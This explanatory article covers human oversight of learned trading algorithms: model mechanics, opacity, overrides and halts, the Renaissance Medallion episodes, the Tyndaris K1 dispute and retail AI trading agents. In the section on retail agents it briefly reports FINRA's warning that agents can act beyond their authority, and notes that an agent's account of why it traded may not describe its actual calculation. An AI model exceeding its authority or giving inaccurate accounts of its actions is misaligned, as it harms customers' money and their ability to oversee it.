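# Human intervention in automated trading: overriding algorithms that supervisors cannot fully interpret

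## How does a learned trading algorithm work, and what can its supervisor see and do?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs choose, send and cancel orders for shares, futures, options and other financial instruments. Banks, hedge funds and proprietary trading firms (companies that trade with their own money) run such programs. In *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, the sociologist Christian Borch (2022) cites estimates that fully automated algorithms account for 99% of order volume on certain stock markets. Early trading programs were hand-coded algorithms, which follow rules that people wrote. Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of firms have added or switched to learned trading algorithms, whose decision rules come from a computer's search through past data.

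Each of these programs has a supervisor, such as a trader, risk officer or fund manager, with authority to change or stop it while it runs. An override changes what the algorithm would have done, for example by cutting its positions. A halt stops it from trading altogether. The supervisor of a learned algorithm often has to choose between overriding it, halting it and doing nothing, without knowing why it sent the order that caused concern. The order may come from a fault in the code or the data, or it may be a sound response to a pattern that nobody on the desk has noticed, and for a while the two can look the same.

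### The path of one order

Execution algorithms only carry out a decision that a person or another system has already made, such as buying a million shares over an afternoon without pushing up the price. A trading algorithm in the stricter sense also makes the investment decision. The example here is of the stricter kind, and its numbers are invented and far smaller than real ones.

Suppose the program follows a single company's shares. The exchange publishes an order book, which lists the prices and quantities at which others are offering to buy and sell. Buyers want 9,000 shares and sellers offer 3,000. The program reduces this data to a few inputs, called features. One is the order book imbalance, which is the difference between the shares wanted and offered, divided by their total, or (9,000 − 3,000) / 12,000 = 0.5. Another is the recent price trend, measured in hundredths of a percent.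 The price has risen by 0.02% in ten seconds, so this input is 2. A third input is the product of these two, which is 1.

Next comes the prediction. The model gives each input a weight and adds up the results:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score of 0.2 into a probability of about 55% that the price will be higher a second from now. This model, called logistic regression, is one of the simplest in use.

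The program converts the probability into a target position, the number of shares the firm should hold. Here the rule is 1,000 × (2 × probability − 1), so a 50% forecast means holding nothing and a 55% forecast means holding 100 shares. The firm already has 40, so the program needs to buy 60. It can pay the sellers' price at once, or join the queue of buyers at a lower price and risk that nobody sells. Before the order goes to the exchange, automatic checks compare it with the firm's limits, including a maximum position of 300 shares. The exchange matches the order with a seller and reports the trade, the firm's position changes, and the program repeats the calculation with new data.

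Real systems differ mainly in the first two steps. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) studied trading firms under its supervision in 2022, and its report, *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, describes models with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Most of these were variations on order book quantities, imbalance, price trend and volatility. For example, a firm might use the imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds as three separate inputs. The models hardly used company fundamentals. Slower strategies draw on other material, and *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, mentions social media posts and the text of financial reports.

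### Rules people wrote and rules fitted to data

The AFM compares a hand-coded trading program with a learned one. For the hand-coded program, experienced traders agree on what they think moves the price and choose the thresholds. For example, the program might predict a further rise if the share has risen by more than 1% in the past ten seconds. In the learned program, a logistic regression with 1,000 inputs makes the prediction. Both programs then use the same line of code to send a buy order if the prediction is "up".

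To fit the model, the computer predicts the next price move at a large number of past moments for which that move is on record, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. It repeats this until further adjustment stops helping. This is called supervised learning, and nearly all the models that the AFM found in live trading used it. People still choose the data, the inputs and the type of model, but not individual weights such as the −0.3.

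A neural network extends the same arithmetic. It computes many weighted sums of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function to each (commonly one that replaces negative results with zero), and feeds the results into another layer of weighted sums. The nonlinear functions let the network represent patterns that a single sum cannot. The network also needs many more weights, because a first layer of 100 sums over 1,000 inputs already requires 100,000 of them.

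In all these cases, the program learns only how to forecast. People wrote the instructions that turn a forecast into an order, and the AFM found those instructions limited to sending, amending and cancelling orders. With reinforcement learning, the program also learns which actions to take. It tries out actions in a simulator or a real market, and each action that leads to a better final result, such as more profit, becomes more likely the next time a similar situation comes up. The AFM's example is a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices to both buyers and sellers. Its program has learned that a buy order at the fifth-best price level did best in the past when the order book looked as it does now, so it places one there. The programmer set the available price levels but cannot know in advance which one the program will pick. The supervisor therefore no longer has a readable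 rule linking the forecast to the order.

### Why a fitted model is opaque

Opacity here means that neither the makers nor the users of a model can say why it gave a particular output. This is different from secrecy, because the firm can inspect every weight in the model.

Interactions between inputs make a model's weights hard to interpret. In the three-weight model above, order book imbalance has a weight of 0.8, but it is also part of the third input, so its full effect on the forecast is 0.8 − 0.3 × trend. A surplus of buyers therefore raises the forecast when the trend is 2 and slightly lowers it when the trend is 3. This is easy to work out for three weights, but 100 basic inputs have 4,950 possible pairs, before counting any combination of three. The AFM points out that order book imbalance might be part of ten such combinations in a real model. If another trader places misleading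 orders to distort the imbalance, the damage could go unnoticed for longer than it would in a hand-coded program.

Financial signals are also weak. A forecast that is right 52% of the time can be worth having if the firm trades often and at low cost, but it takes around 2,500 independent trades for that record to be two standard errors above chance. A supervisor therefore can't judge the forecast from one losing order. When several inputs are nearly identical, such as three versions of the imbalance, the fitting procedure can divide the weight among them in many ways that predict equally well, so the size of any single weight means little.

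Firms have to update their models as the market changes. Those in the AFM study updated the weights regularly, so an account of how a model behaved last month may no longer hold. Refitting does not help much with events that have no precedent in the data. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) notes that markets under stress depart from the historical patterns on which firms train and validate their models. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022), which draws on 213 interviews with people in the business, similarly finds that some forms of machine learning shift the risk towards dramatic changes in market conditions. It also finds that firms lack insight into how and why the systems produce their rules.

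### Three meanings of "inexplicable"

A supervisor who calls an order inexplicable may mean that it has no economic explanation, that is, nobody can say why the pattern should make money, who is on the other side of the trade, or why they keep losing. Firms often accept this. As the AFM observes, a firm need not understand why an input has predictive value to add it to the model. Even a fully readable model, such as a regression with one input and one weight, can lack an economic explanation, because the input may be something that no economist would have thought of.

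An algorithm can also be hard to interpret because nobody can trace how a neural network got from its inputs to a particular order at a particular moment, even though its overall strategy may make sense, such as buying when buyers outnumber sellers. Borch writes that deep neural networks, which have many layers, can be so complex that their own developers cannot work out why they make specific investment decisions. Attribution methods address this problem by dividing a model's output among its inputs, but they do little when the strategy lacks an economic rationale.

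Or the algorithm may be doing something new, such as sending more orders than it ever has or selling in conditions in which it has never sold before. This can happen with any program, even one whose code people can fully understand. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when its system unexpectedly activated some old hand-coded algorithms. New behaviour is the easiest of the three to detect, because a computer can compare today's orders with past ones. But a learned algorithm should also behave in new ways when the market does, so new behaviour alone doesn't establish that something is wrong.

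### What the supervisor sees and can change

The supervisor's screen shows profit and loss (usually updated through the day), the firm's positions, the rate at which the algorithm sends and cancels orders, and alerts when any of these nears a limit. Any of these can mislead. Profit is noisy, and a large position may be exactly what the strategy calls for. A sudden jump in the order rate is a better sign of a program stuck in a loop, though a burst of news can also cause such a jump.

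Most firms in the AFM's study argued that a trading algorithm should be judged by its orders and trades, however it arrives at them, and that monitoring its behaviour is enough. The argument has some force, since a hand-coded program can do just as much damage. The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to have disrupted the market, somebody must be able to explain its behaviour to establish whether the trading was legitimate.

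Several people supervise the algorithm, with different powers. The trader runs the strategy day to day and is usually the first to notice something odd. The risk officer sets the limits and can enforce them against the trader's wishes, so firms tend to keep the job outside the trading desk. The compliance officer looks for orders, profitable or not, that might break market rules. The model validator works mostly before trading starts, checking the data, the fitting and the backtest (a trial of the strategy on past data), and can advise against letting a model trade at all. Keeping a model out of live trading is called a refusal, and retiring one already in use is called a withdrawal.

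Interventions on a running algorithm range from mild to drastic. Suppose the order in the example has gone through and the firm now holds its 100 shares.

- Lower a limit. The supervisor cuts the maximum position from 300 shares to 150. Nothing happens, because the target is 100. The new limit matters only if the forecast strengthens.
- Scale down. The supervisor halves every target. The algorithm now wants 50 shares and sells 50, so even this modest step sends an order to the market.
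- Disable a signal. The supervisor switches off an input that looks suspect and leaves the rest running.
- Cancel orders. The supervisor withdraws whatever is waiting on the exchange. The firm still owns its shares and still loses money if the price falls. Unless someone also blocks new orders, the program will probably send the same ones again, since its target has not changed. A kill switch does both jobs.
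- Close positions. The supervisor sells everything. This ends the exposure, at the cost of accepting whatever price buyers will pay at that moment.

With a learned model, disabling a signal may be the least predictable of these interventions, though it looks the most precise. The computer fitted the weights together, so each one partly corrects for the others. If the supervisor switches off the third input in the example to make the algorithm more cautious, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability goes from 55% to 62%, and the target more than doubles, from 100 shares to about 245. In a hand-coded program, someone could have read the rule and foreseen this. Lowering the limit to 150 first would at least have contained the mistake. Limits and scaling act on the part of the system that people wrote, so their effects are easier to foresee.

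### How widely firms use learned algorithms

Specialist high-speed traders have used machine learning in most of their algorithms for some years. The AFM's 2022 fieldwork at four major firms, summarized in *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, found that 80% to 100% of their algorithms trading equities and futures relied on machine learning. None of the firms used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it promising. Bagattini (2024), an economist at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), still described neural networks and self-updating models as rare across securities markets, while simpler fitted models were widespread. By April 2026 the AFM was describing self-learning models that route orders between exchanges and vary the pace at which large orders reach the market.

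Broader surveys give much lower numbers. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports on 728 responses that regulators collected in the third quarter of 2025. Firms listed 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Yet six days before presenting those results, ESMA (2026) had issued a briefing meant to make supervision of algorithmic trading more consistent across the EU. ESMA said the briefing also touched on AI because of its "extended use" in such trading.

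The figures conflict less than they seem to. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, and only eight of the 728 were Dutch, so the survey largely missed the kind of firm the AFM had visited. It also counted projects rather than orders, and one project at a large trading firm can send more orders than hundreds of small asset managers. Wording may matter too. The AFM found that a firm might answer "no" when asked whether it uses machine learning in trading, and "yes" when asked whether its algorithms use a price or volatility estimate from a fitted model. Neither regulator measured the most useful figure, the share of orders that learned algorithms send.

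Outside the specialists, adoption is partial and growing. An AFM analysis of 323 Dutch institutions found that 53% used AI for some purpose or intended to within a year, according to a summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026). Larger fund managers and proprietary traders were ahead. In North America, InvestmentNews' *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders* reports that 15% of traders at investment institutions had built in-house AI into their trade execution, and another quarter planned to within twelve months.

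The newest trading algorithms are language-model agents, which are chatbot models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let them place orders. Professional firms have been wary of them. The AFM wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by agents was not widespread and typically remained subject to human-designed approvals. In ESMA's survey, firms classed only 5% of their AI uses as highly autonomous, with the human "out of the loop". In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders speaking in November cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

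Retail brokers have moved much faster. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened its accounts to AI assistants in June 2026. It also reports a warning from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, that agents can act beyond their authority. That same month, Interactive Brokers (2026), a large online broker, still required clients to review and confirm every AI-generated instruction before an order went to market. In October, a further release from Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorise an AI to watch more than 75,000 instruments and trade on criteria the clients had defined. Bulusu (2026) noted in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that the AI could do this without approval for each trade.

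The largest rollout is at Robinhood, which in late September began offering agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool, and that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts produced all of that activity, each averaged about 200 transactions a day, more than most people would want to confirm one at a time. Robinhood makes confirmation optional, gives the agent a separate account, and lets the customer cap how much it can trade at once.

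These agents are learned algorithms that, unusually, can answer questions in fluent English. A customer can ask one why it bought a share, but the answer is another output of the same network and may not describe the calculation that led to the order. The customer also does the work that a trading firm divides among a trader, a risk officer, a compliance officer and a validator. One of Robinhood's features runs a strategy continuously overnight, so a sleeping customer who has turned confirmation off relies on the limits already in place.

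## What happened when managers overrode a running trading system?

Most of the detailed public accounts of people overriding a trading system come from one American firm, Renaissance Technologies. The mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons founded it, and its Medallion fund averaged gains of 66% a year before fees over three decades. Medallion trades almost entirely for the firm's own staff, so the fund has few outside investors to inform, and Renaissance has good reason to keep its methods secret.

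The fullest source is *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) by the Wall Street Journal reporter Gregory Zuckerman. According to the host of an Intercontinental Exchange podcast, it draws on 400 interviews, including more than 30 with current and former Renaissance employees and over ten hours with Simons. Simons would not discuss some topics. Some interviewees were recalling events from about forty years earlier, and outsiders can't check their memories against the firm's trading records.

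### Simons's early systems

In 1978 Simons started a company called Monemetrics to trade currencies, and recruited another mathematician, Leonard Baum, to help build a trading system. They later added bonds and commodities. In Zuckerman's account, one of their programs then put about two-thirds of its money into futures on Maine potatoes (contracts to buy potatoes later at a price fixed now). The US commodities regulator objected that Simons was close to cornering the market, and he had to close the position. Simons and Baum did not understand the reasons for the program's trades, and they soon lost confidence in it and stopped using it.

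This was a forced override, after which the system was withdrawn. The system was only distantly related to today's learned algorithms. It used past prices, but it was crude, and the two men still made many trades on instinct. It is also unclear whether the program's forecast was wrong, since the potatoes might have made money. The position was too large either way, and a cap on any single holding would have prevented that without anyone having to understand the forecast.

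In 1987, James Ax, whom Simons had hired to develop better models, overrode a model that had issued no puzzling order and bought Eurodollar futures against its output. These contracts gain value when short-term dollar interest rates fall, as they did after the stock market crash that October. According to Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman*, a set of notes on the book, the trade helped the fund avoid the crash and finish the year with a double-digit gain. Around this period another recruit, René Carmona, had proposed a machine learning approach in which the system read the data and suggested trades itself. It worked, though the group did not know why it made its decisions. It is unclear how far Carmona's method shaped the model that Ax overrode. The outcome is also weak evidence of skill, because it is a single bet, and people remember it partly because a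 famous crash followed.

Simons wanted to make a similar bet in 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and the price of gold jumped, and he asked to override the system to buy gold. Elwyn Berlekamp, who had taken charge of Medallion the year before, refused. Berlekamp had rebuilt the fund to work like a casino, with a small statistical advantage on each of many trades, most lasting between a day and a half and a week and a half. A large bet on one war would have made little use of that advantage. Overrides that someone talked the boss out of are rarely reported, and we don't know how often they occur at other firms.

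The next case, in 2000, is the closest to a routine repair. Medallion had a strategy that bought any share that had risen the previous week. When the boom in internet companies ended, those shares fell and the fund lost heavily. Its managers switched the strategy off, and the fund became profitable again. They could easily explain the loss because the rule was simple enough for anyone to see why it would fail when a boom ended. Medallion ran as a single combined system, but the faulty part was apparently distinct enough to remove without disrupting the rest. The recovery is consistent with the managers' diagnosis, though the worst of the downturn may have passed by then.

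In 1997, Medallion's researchers could not fully explain more than half of the signals they were finding. They used a signal if it was not complete nonsense and had a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern that strong less than one time in a hundred. If a firm tested 10,000 worthless patterns, about 100 would pass that threshold. The researchers also checked that a pattern held consistently over time, which removes some of these, but nobody could be sure of having removed them all. Staff could read every line of the source code, but the patterns and the way the system combined them were hard to interpret. One senior employee told Zuckerman that the firm could not explain any individual bet, because each depended on all the others.

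### How quantitative funds lost money in August 2007

Medallion lost about $1 billion over a few days in the second week of August 2007. Other funds that traded on computer models also lost heavily. Teitelbaum (2007), in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, reported that Morgan Stanley's quantitative traders lost $390 million in one day, and that Goldman Sachs's Global Alpha fund fell by more than 25% over the first nine months of the year.

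Many of the funds that suffered were market-neutral. Such a fund buys shares its model ranks as cheap and sells short those it ranks as expensive (it borrows the shares, sells them and buys them back later). If the two sides are equal in size, a rise or fall in the whole market largely cancels out, and the fund earns the difference in return between the shares it bought and those it sold short. That difference is small, so the fund borrows money to multiply it.

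Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that the losses began when someone had to close at least one large portfolio of this kind very quickly. They thought the most likely seller was a fund with several strategies or a bank's trading desk, which might have needed cash to cover losses elsewhere. To close its positions, the seller had to sell the shares it owned, which pushed their prices down, and buy back the shares it had sold short, which pushed their prices up. Any other fund with similar positions then lost money on both its owned and its shorted shares, even though nothing had happened to the companies.

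An invented example shows how losses spread between funds. A fund with $1 billion of capital owns $4 billion of shares and has sold $4 billion short, so its positions total eight times its capital. The shares it owns fall by 2.5% and those it has sold short rise by 2.5%. It loses $100 million on each side, a fifth of its capital. Its positions still total $8 billion, which is now ten times its remaining $800 million. To get back to eight times, it must close $1.6 billion of positions, which moves prices against other funds with similar positions. Even a manager who trusts every forecast may have to close positions, because the lender can insist on it.

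Khandani and Lo also simulated a hand-coded strategy simple enough to write in one line. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

position in a share = −(its return − average return) / number of shares

If the average share falls by 1% and one share falls by 3%, the strategy buys that share in proportion to the two-point gap. Without borrowing, it lost 6.85% between Tuesday 7 August and Thursday 9 August, about 12 times the standard deviation of its daily returns (a measure of how much they usually vary). On Friday it gained 5.92%, leaving it a little over 1% down. A manager who closed every position on Thursday night would have missed that recovery and been left with nearly the whole loss.

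A strategy of this type cannot recognise forced selling. When a share's price drops without bad news, the rule treats the share as cheaper and buys more of it. The shares were in fact underpriced in August 2007, but buying more could still have ruined a fund whose lenders called in their loans on the Thursday.

Khandani and Lo (2011) later refined the account using data on individual transactions, and found signs that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. Their simulations pointed to a burst of forced selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, market makers also pulled back, so each sale moved prices further.

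This account is inferred from prices, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions conjectures, but other evidence fits it well. Teitelbaum noted that Renaissance and its rival AQR shared four of their ten largest shareholdings that June. The speed of the rebound also counts against the obvious alternative, that the funds' models had stopped working. The people in charge also had this explanation available at the time. Simons wrote to investors on 9 August that Renaissance appeared to be caught in "a large wave of de-leveraging", Burton reported the next day in *Renaissance Technologies Hedge Fund Declines 8.7% in August*. The letter concerned a separate Renaissance fund, open to outside investors, which had lost 8.7% since the start of the month.

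So Simons could explain the losses reasonably well even though nobody could explain many of Medallion's individual trades. But he could not know how much the other funds still had to sell.

### Did Simons override Medallion?

The two main accounts of what he did disagree. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* (2016) relied on unnamed insiders. According to a passage from it reproduced in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson*, Medallion lost around a fifth of its value, and executives were on the verge of cutting its positions when the market rebounded. The fund ended the year up 85.9%, and the executives drew the lesson "Don't mess with the models."

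In Zuckerman's book, Simons cut the fund's positions, arguing that the firm's job was to survive and that it could always rebuild them later. Peter Brown, one of the scientists behind the trading system, had wanted to leave it alone. Some employees complained afterwards that the sales had cost the fund a good deal of profit, and Simons replied that he would do the same again. CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020) also describes an override with "panicked sales" on at least one occasion, but this isn't separate confirmation because the reviewer took it from the book.

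Zuckerman's account is more credible on whether any selling took place, because he spoke to far more people, including Simons, who had no obvious reason to invent an override that his own staff criticised. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. If the selling began late in the week and stopped when prices turned, some insiders could fairly remember it as a cut that barely started.

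Medallion's return for the month supports the view that the cut in positions was small or late. Teitelbaum reported that the fund gained 3.9% over the whole of August. If it lost a fifth of its value early in the month, each $100 fell to $80 and then rose to $103.90, a recovery of about 30% in roughly three weeks. The fund had about $6 billion in July, so a $1 billion loss may have been closer to a sixth of its value, and the recovery closer to 25%. A fund that had closed most of its positions would have struggled to earn that much, although Medallion traded in many markets and may have found unusually good opportunities in the aftermath.

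Medallion was also a largely learned system by 2007. Simons called the firm's work "a very big exercise in machine learning". But people had built in safeguards that tended to reduce its positions automatically when markets became volatile or a strategy did badly. Any cut Simons ordered would have come on top of those reductions, which makes the cost of his own decision even harder to estimate.

The rebound shows that the model's forecasts had not failed, but it doesn't show that cutting was a mistake, because the people deciding on Thursday did not know what would happen on Friday. Suppose cutting would cost the fund 5% of its value if prices recovered, and holding on carried a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. The expected loss from holding on would be 10%, twice the cost of the cut, even though the cut would look foolish nine times out of ten. Nobody knows the real odds, but The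 Reformed Broker, which recommends leaving models alone, concedes that a fund trading with borrowed money must also consider its survival.

Some retellings also include an episode from late 2018, when American share prices fell sharply. The CFA Institute review describes Simons as having briefly lost faith in his trading system. In the book, however, Simons calls the manager of his family's money to ask whether he should protect himself against further falls. The call was about his personal wealth, so it is not evidence that anyone overrode Medallion's system.

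### Tyndaris v MMWWVWM

The best-documented halt of an AI-run account comes from a lawsuit. In 2017 the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan, through his company MMWWVWM (VWM), hired the Monaco investment manager Tyndaris to run an account with a system called K1. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), drawing on the parties' court filings, explains that VWM wanted trading without human intervention to remove emotion and bias. Tyndaris said that K1 could apply machine learning to live news and social media to predict market sentiment, and that the firm had tested the system extensively on past data and in live trading.

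Trading started in December 2017. K1 produced at most one trade each morning, and for days it produced none because it found no clear enough trend. On the morning of 14 February 2018 it forecast a rise, and Goldman Sachs received an order for $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The index then fell on news that US inflation had risen faster than expected. According to Bloomberg's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, a stop-loss, an instruction to sell once losses reach a set level, closed the position at 1.4% below the purchase price. The account lost $20.5 million, and the index rebounded within hours.

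A stop-loss is an override set in advance that closes a position regardless of the model's forecast. In this case, it made permanent a loss that might have been brief. Li's lawyers attacked the threshold as "crude and inappropriate". On another day, the same stop-loss could have saved the account far more than it cost here.

The parties disagreed about who had set the stop-loss. Li said that Tyndaris had promised a new one each day, which K1 would calculate from conditions such as volatility. Raffaele Costa, who had sold him the investment, denied this and said he had told Li that people would choose the level. Daniel Mattes, whose company built K1, told Bloomberg that the software only produced signals about market sentiment, and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them. If Mattes was right, K1 supplied a learned forecast to a procedure that people had designed, and the stop-loss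 was not learned. Li had asked for a fund without human intervention, so people may have been more involved in the trading than he knew.

VWM wrote to Tyndaris demanding that trading stop until further notice. Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reports that the arrangement had lasted about two months and that total losses came to about $22 million, less than 1% of the account's peak notional size of $2.5 billion. But nearly all of that money was lost in one day, on a trade the client had no way to assess. The complaint in court was about what he had been led to expect.

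Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The High Court in London would have had to consider how K1 worked, how well Tyndaris had tested it, whether Tyndaris had the expertise to run it, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The case has a 2020 High Court citation, but the parties settled that May. Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025) reports that the settlement left those issues without a judgment.

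The allegations on both sides therefore remain unproven. The size and timing of the February trade are more certain, since the parties argued mainly about who was to blame for it. It is unknown whether the halt helped VWM, because that depends on what K1 would have earned afterwards.

A ruling might have been useful well beyond this case. In B2C2 v Quoine, a Singapore dispute over a hand-coded trading program, the judge called the program "largely deterministic" and looked to what its programmer knew and intended when writing it. Simmons & Simmons point out that a court might take a different approach to a system that operates independently of its programmers. The programmer of a fitted model may never have had a particular trade in mind.

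### Recent losses and the cases nobody reports

No override from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a public account as detailed as those of Medallion and K1. Quantitative equity funds lost money in small amounts over many weeks in the summer of 2025, as shares that many of them had sold short kept rising. Some managers probably reduced their positions by hand, but the decline was so gradual that nobody had to decide on a particular day. Reporters could write about the funds' returns but had little evidence of who had intervened or how.

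The older cases are a poor sample for the same reason. Suppose that traders across the industry override their systems 1,000 times in a year, and that 20 of these overrides gain or lose more than $10 million. If the press reports a quarter of the large ones and none of the others, the public record for the year contains only five cases. A reader would conclude that overrides usually matter a great deal, even though 98% of them made little difference. Routine overrides, such as halving a position before an election or pausing a program while someone checks a data feed, appear only in a firm's log.

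The record is also biased toward successful firms. Zuckerman wrote about Renaissance because it had made more money than anyone else, and a firm with that history has survived all its overrides, good and bad. The Novel Investor notes report that Simons's overrides always worked out and raise the question of whether this was luck or skill, which Renaissance's record alone cannot answer. If a hundred fund managers had each made a few such decisions at random, some would have a perfect record, and they would be the most likely to have books written about them. Managers who sold at the bottom in 2007 and then closed their funds had much less reason to give interviews.

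Lawsuits, by contrast, overrepresent interventions that lost money. A lawsuit requires a loss and an injured party outside the firm, so a court will rarely hear about a halt that saved money. Even many losses never reach a court. When a prop trading firm overrides its algorithm and loses, it has no client to sue it, and when a bank does the same, the loss is absorbed into its quarterly results. Bloomberg called the Tyndaris case the first known court fight over investment losses from an autonomous machine, but many similar losses could have occurred earlier without leading to a lawsuit.

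Hindsight also affects how people tell the cases that become public. The market recovered on 10 August 2007, so the story of Medallion became a warning against interfering with models. People would have drawn the opposite lesson from the same hesitation if the market had fallen for another week. A fairer test would compare every override at a firm, including the dull ones, with a shadow run, which records what the algorithm would have earned had nobody intervened. Few firms publish such comparisons.

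Retail customers, who now run trading agents in large numbers, are the newest supervisors and may be the hardest to study. A customer who switches an agent off after a bad week does so alone, and nobody records why. The broker can see when trading stopped but generally can't tell whether the customer had spotted a fault, needed the money or lost their nerve.

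## Why do some firms refuse models they cannot explain while others trade on them?

A firm that never lets an opaque model trade never has to decide whether to override it. Several large firms refuse to use such models, and have sometimes given up one that had done better in tests than anything else they had. Other firms trade on patterns that nobody can explain. Both groups worry about mistaking luck for a real pattern, but they disagree about how much an explanation protects against that mistake.

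### Refusals and withdrawals

In 2018 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, shelved two neural networks. They modeled liquidity risk, the danger that a fund will be unable to sell its holdings quickly at a reasonable price, and were not trading algorithms. According to *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*, a Risk.net report from a conference that November, the networks beat other models in tests, but BlackRock's quantitative researchers could not explain the output to senior management. "The senior people want to see something they can understand," said Stefano Pasquali, the firm's head of liquidity research. Such caution is easier to understand for a liquidity model, because liquidity matters most in a panic and panics are rare in the data.

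Firms have also rejected trading models they could not explain. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on interviews with 182 people in the industry, 45 of whom used machine learning for investment, trading or risk management. One of them, a quant at a large British hedge fund, had worked on a model that did well over ten years of backtests. "It was the best we had ever done," the quant said. Senior management refused to trade it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. This account comes from someone whose work was rejected, and nobody knows what the model would have earned.

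A quant at an American hedge fund told the researchers that traders never put money on a model they don't understand, and agreed with them. The quant had once priced complicated financial products and remembered how hard it was to predict their behavior in a bad market. Linear regression is intuitive, the quant said, but with a neural network of ten or more layers "you cannot keep track".

The study also describes a firm that accepted an opaque model. A European clearing bank, which guarantees and finances its clients' trades, built a neural network to flag unusual trading by those clients. When it flags something, a risk manager phones the client to ask whether everything is all right. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call, so the bank can accept not knowing exactly what triggered it.

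Unlike BlackRock, JP Morgan put its model into use before withdrawing it. In April 2019 the bank launched Deep Neural Network for Algo Execution (DNA), an algorithm for executing currency trades. Older programs each followed one method. A time-weighted program, for example, spreads a purchase over a few minutes or hours and trades more aggressively near the end if it has fallen behind. DNA combined several such programs and chose among their methods. Reuters' *How to train your machine* (2019) reported that DNA determined how to place the order, at what price and in what style.

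DNA learned partly from simulations of different market conditions. It used reinforcement learning to assess how well each choice about placing orders had worked, aiming to move the market price as little as possible. The Trade's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms* adds that the developers started with the currencies of the G7 countries because these trade most and so supply the most data. The bank hoped eventually to have one algorithm that covered every strategy.

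JP Morgan had phased out DNA by 2023. FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank cited problems with data interpretation and complexity, and switched to simpler models that were easier to explain to clients. The bank's stated reasons did not include poor results, so it is unclear whether DNA traded worse than its replacements or was just harder to sell to clients.

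The bank's own researchers had anticipated this difficulty. In *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*, Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) described a separate JP Morgan system for placing orders. A trade that looks bad now can turn out to be excellent by the end of the day, which makes it hard to define a good decision, let alone explain one. They also wrote that the need to explain decisions limited how complex the system could be. To address this, they divided the work among three learned models. One learned to place patient orders, another learned to place aggressive ones, and a third learned how to combine them. Each model's job was narrow enough for people to have some idea of what it was doing.

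### Why a good backtest can mislead

A model overfits when it captures coincidences in past data that will not recur. Models with more adjustable weights overfit more easily. A regression with twelve weights can reproduce twelve monthly returns exactly even if its inputs are random numbers, in which case it will be useless for predicting the thirteenth.

Firms usually check for overfitting with an out-of-sample test. They fit the model on one period, say 2005 to 2014, and test it on another, say 2015 to 2019. An overfitted model does very well on the first period and badly on the second. Of the 45 machine-learning users whom Hansen and Borch studied, 12 mentioned overfitting as a risk they were trying to reduce. Many preferred simpler models for this reason. *The virtue of simplicity* (Hansen 2020), which draws on related fieldwork, found that quants did not expect to account for every detail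 of a model. They felt they understood it if they grasped its basic logic and could interpret its output.

Opacity removes one of the defences against spurious patterns. If a readable model has learned to buy certain shares on rainy Tuesdays, somebody will notice the rule and delete it before it loses any money. In a neural network, the same rule might be spread over thousands of weights, where nobody would find it. The firm then has to rely on the out-of-sample test, which becomes less reliable each time the researchers see a disappointing result, adjust the model and try again, because they are in effect fitting the model to the test period as well.

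Testing many models causes a similar problem even if each test is run honestly. If a firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies at the 1% level that Medallion's researchers used, about ten will pass by luck. The chance that none passes is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%.

If a team tests enough worthless strategies, the luckiest will look superb. If each strategy's return typically varies by 10 percentage points from year to year around a true average of zero, its average annual return over ten years will typically vary by about 10 / √10 = 3.2 points. The best of 1,000 independent strategies should do about 3.2 times as well as that, so its backtest would show gains of about 10% a year for a decade. Ten good years, like those of the British quant's model, therefore mean little until one knows how many models the team had tried. The record is impressive if the model was the third, but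 luck could explain it if the model was the best of a thousand.

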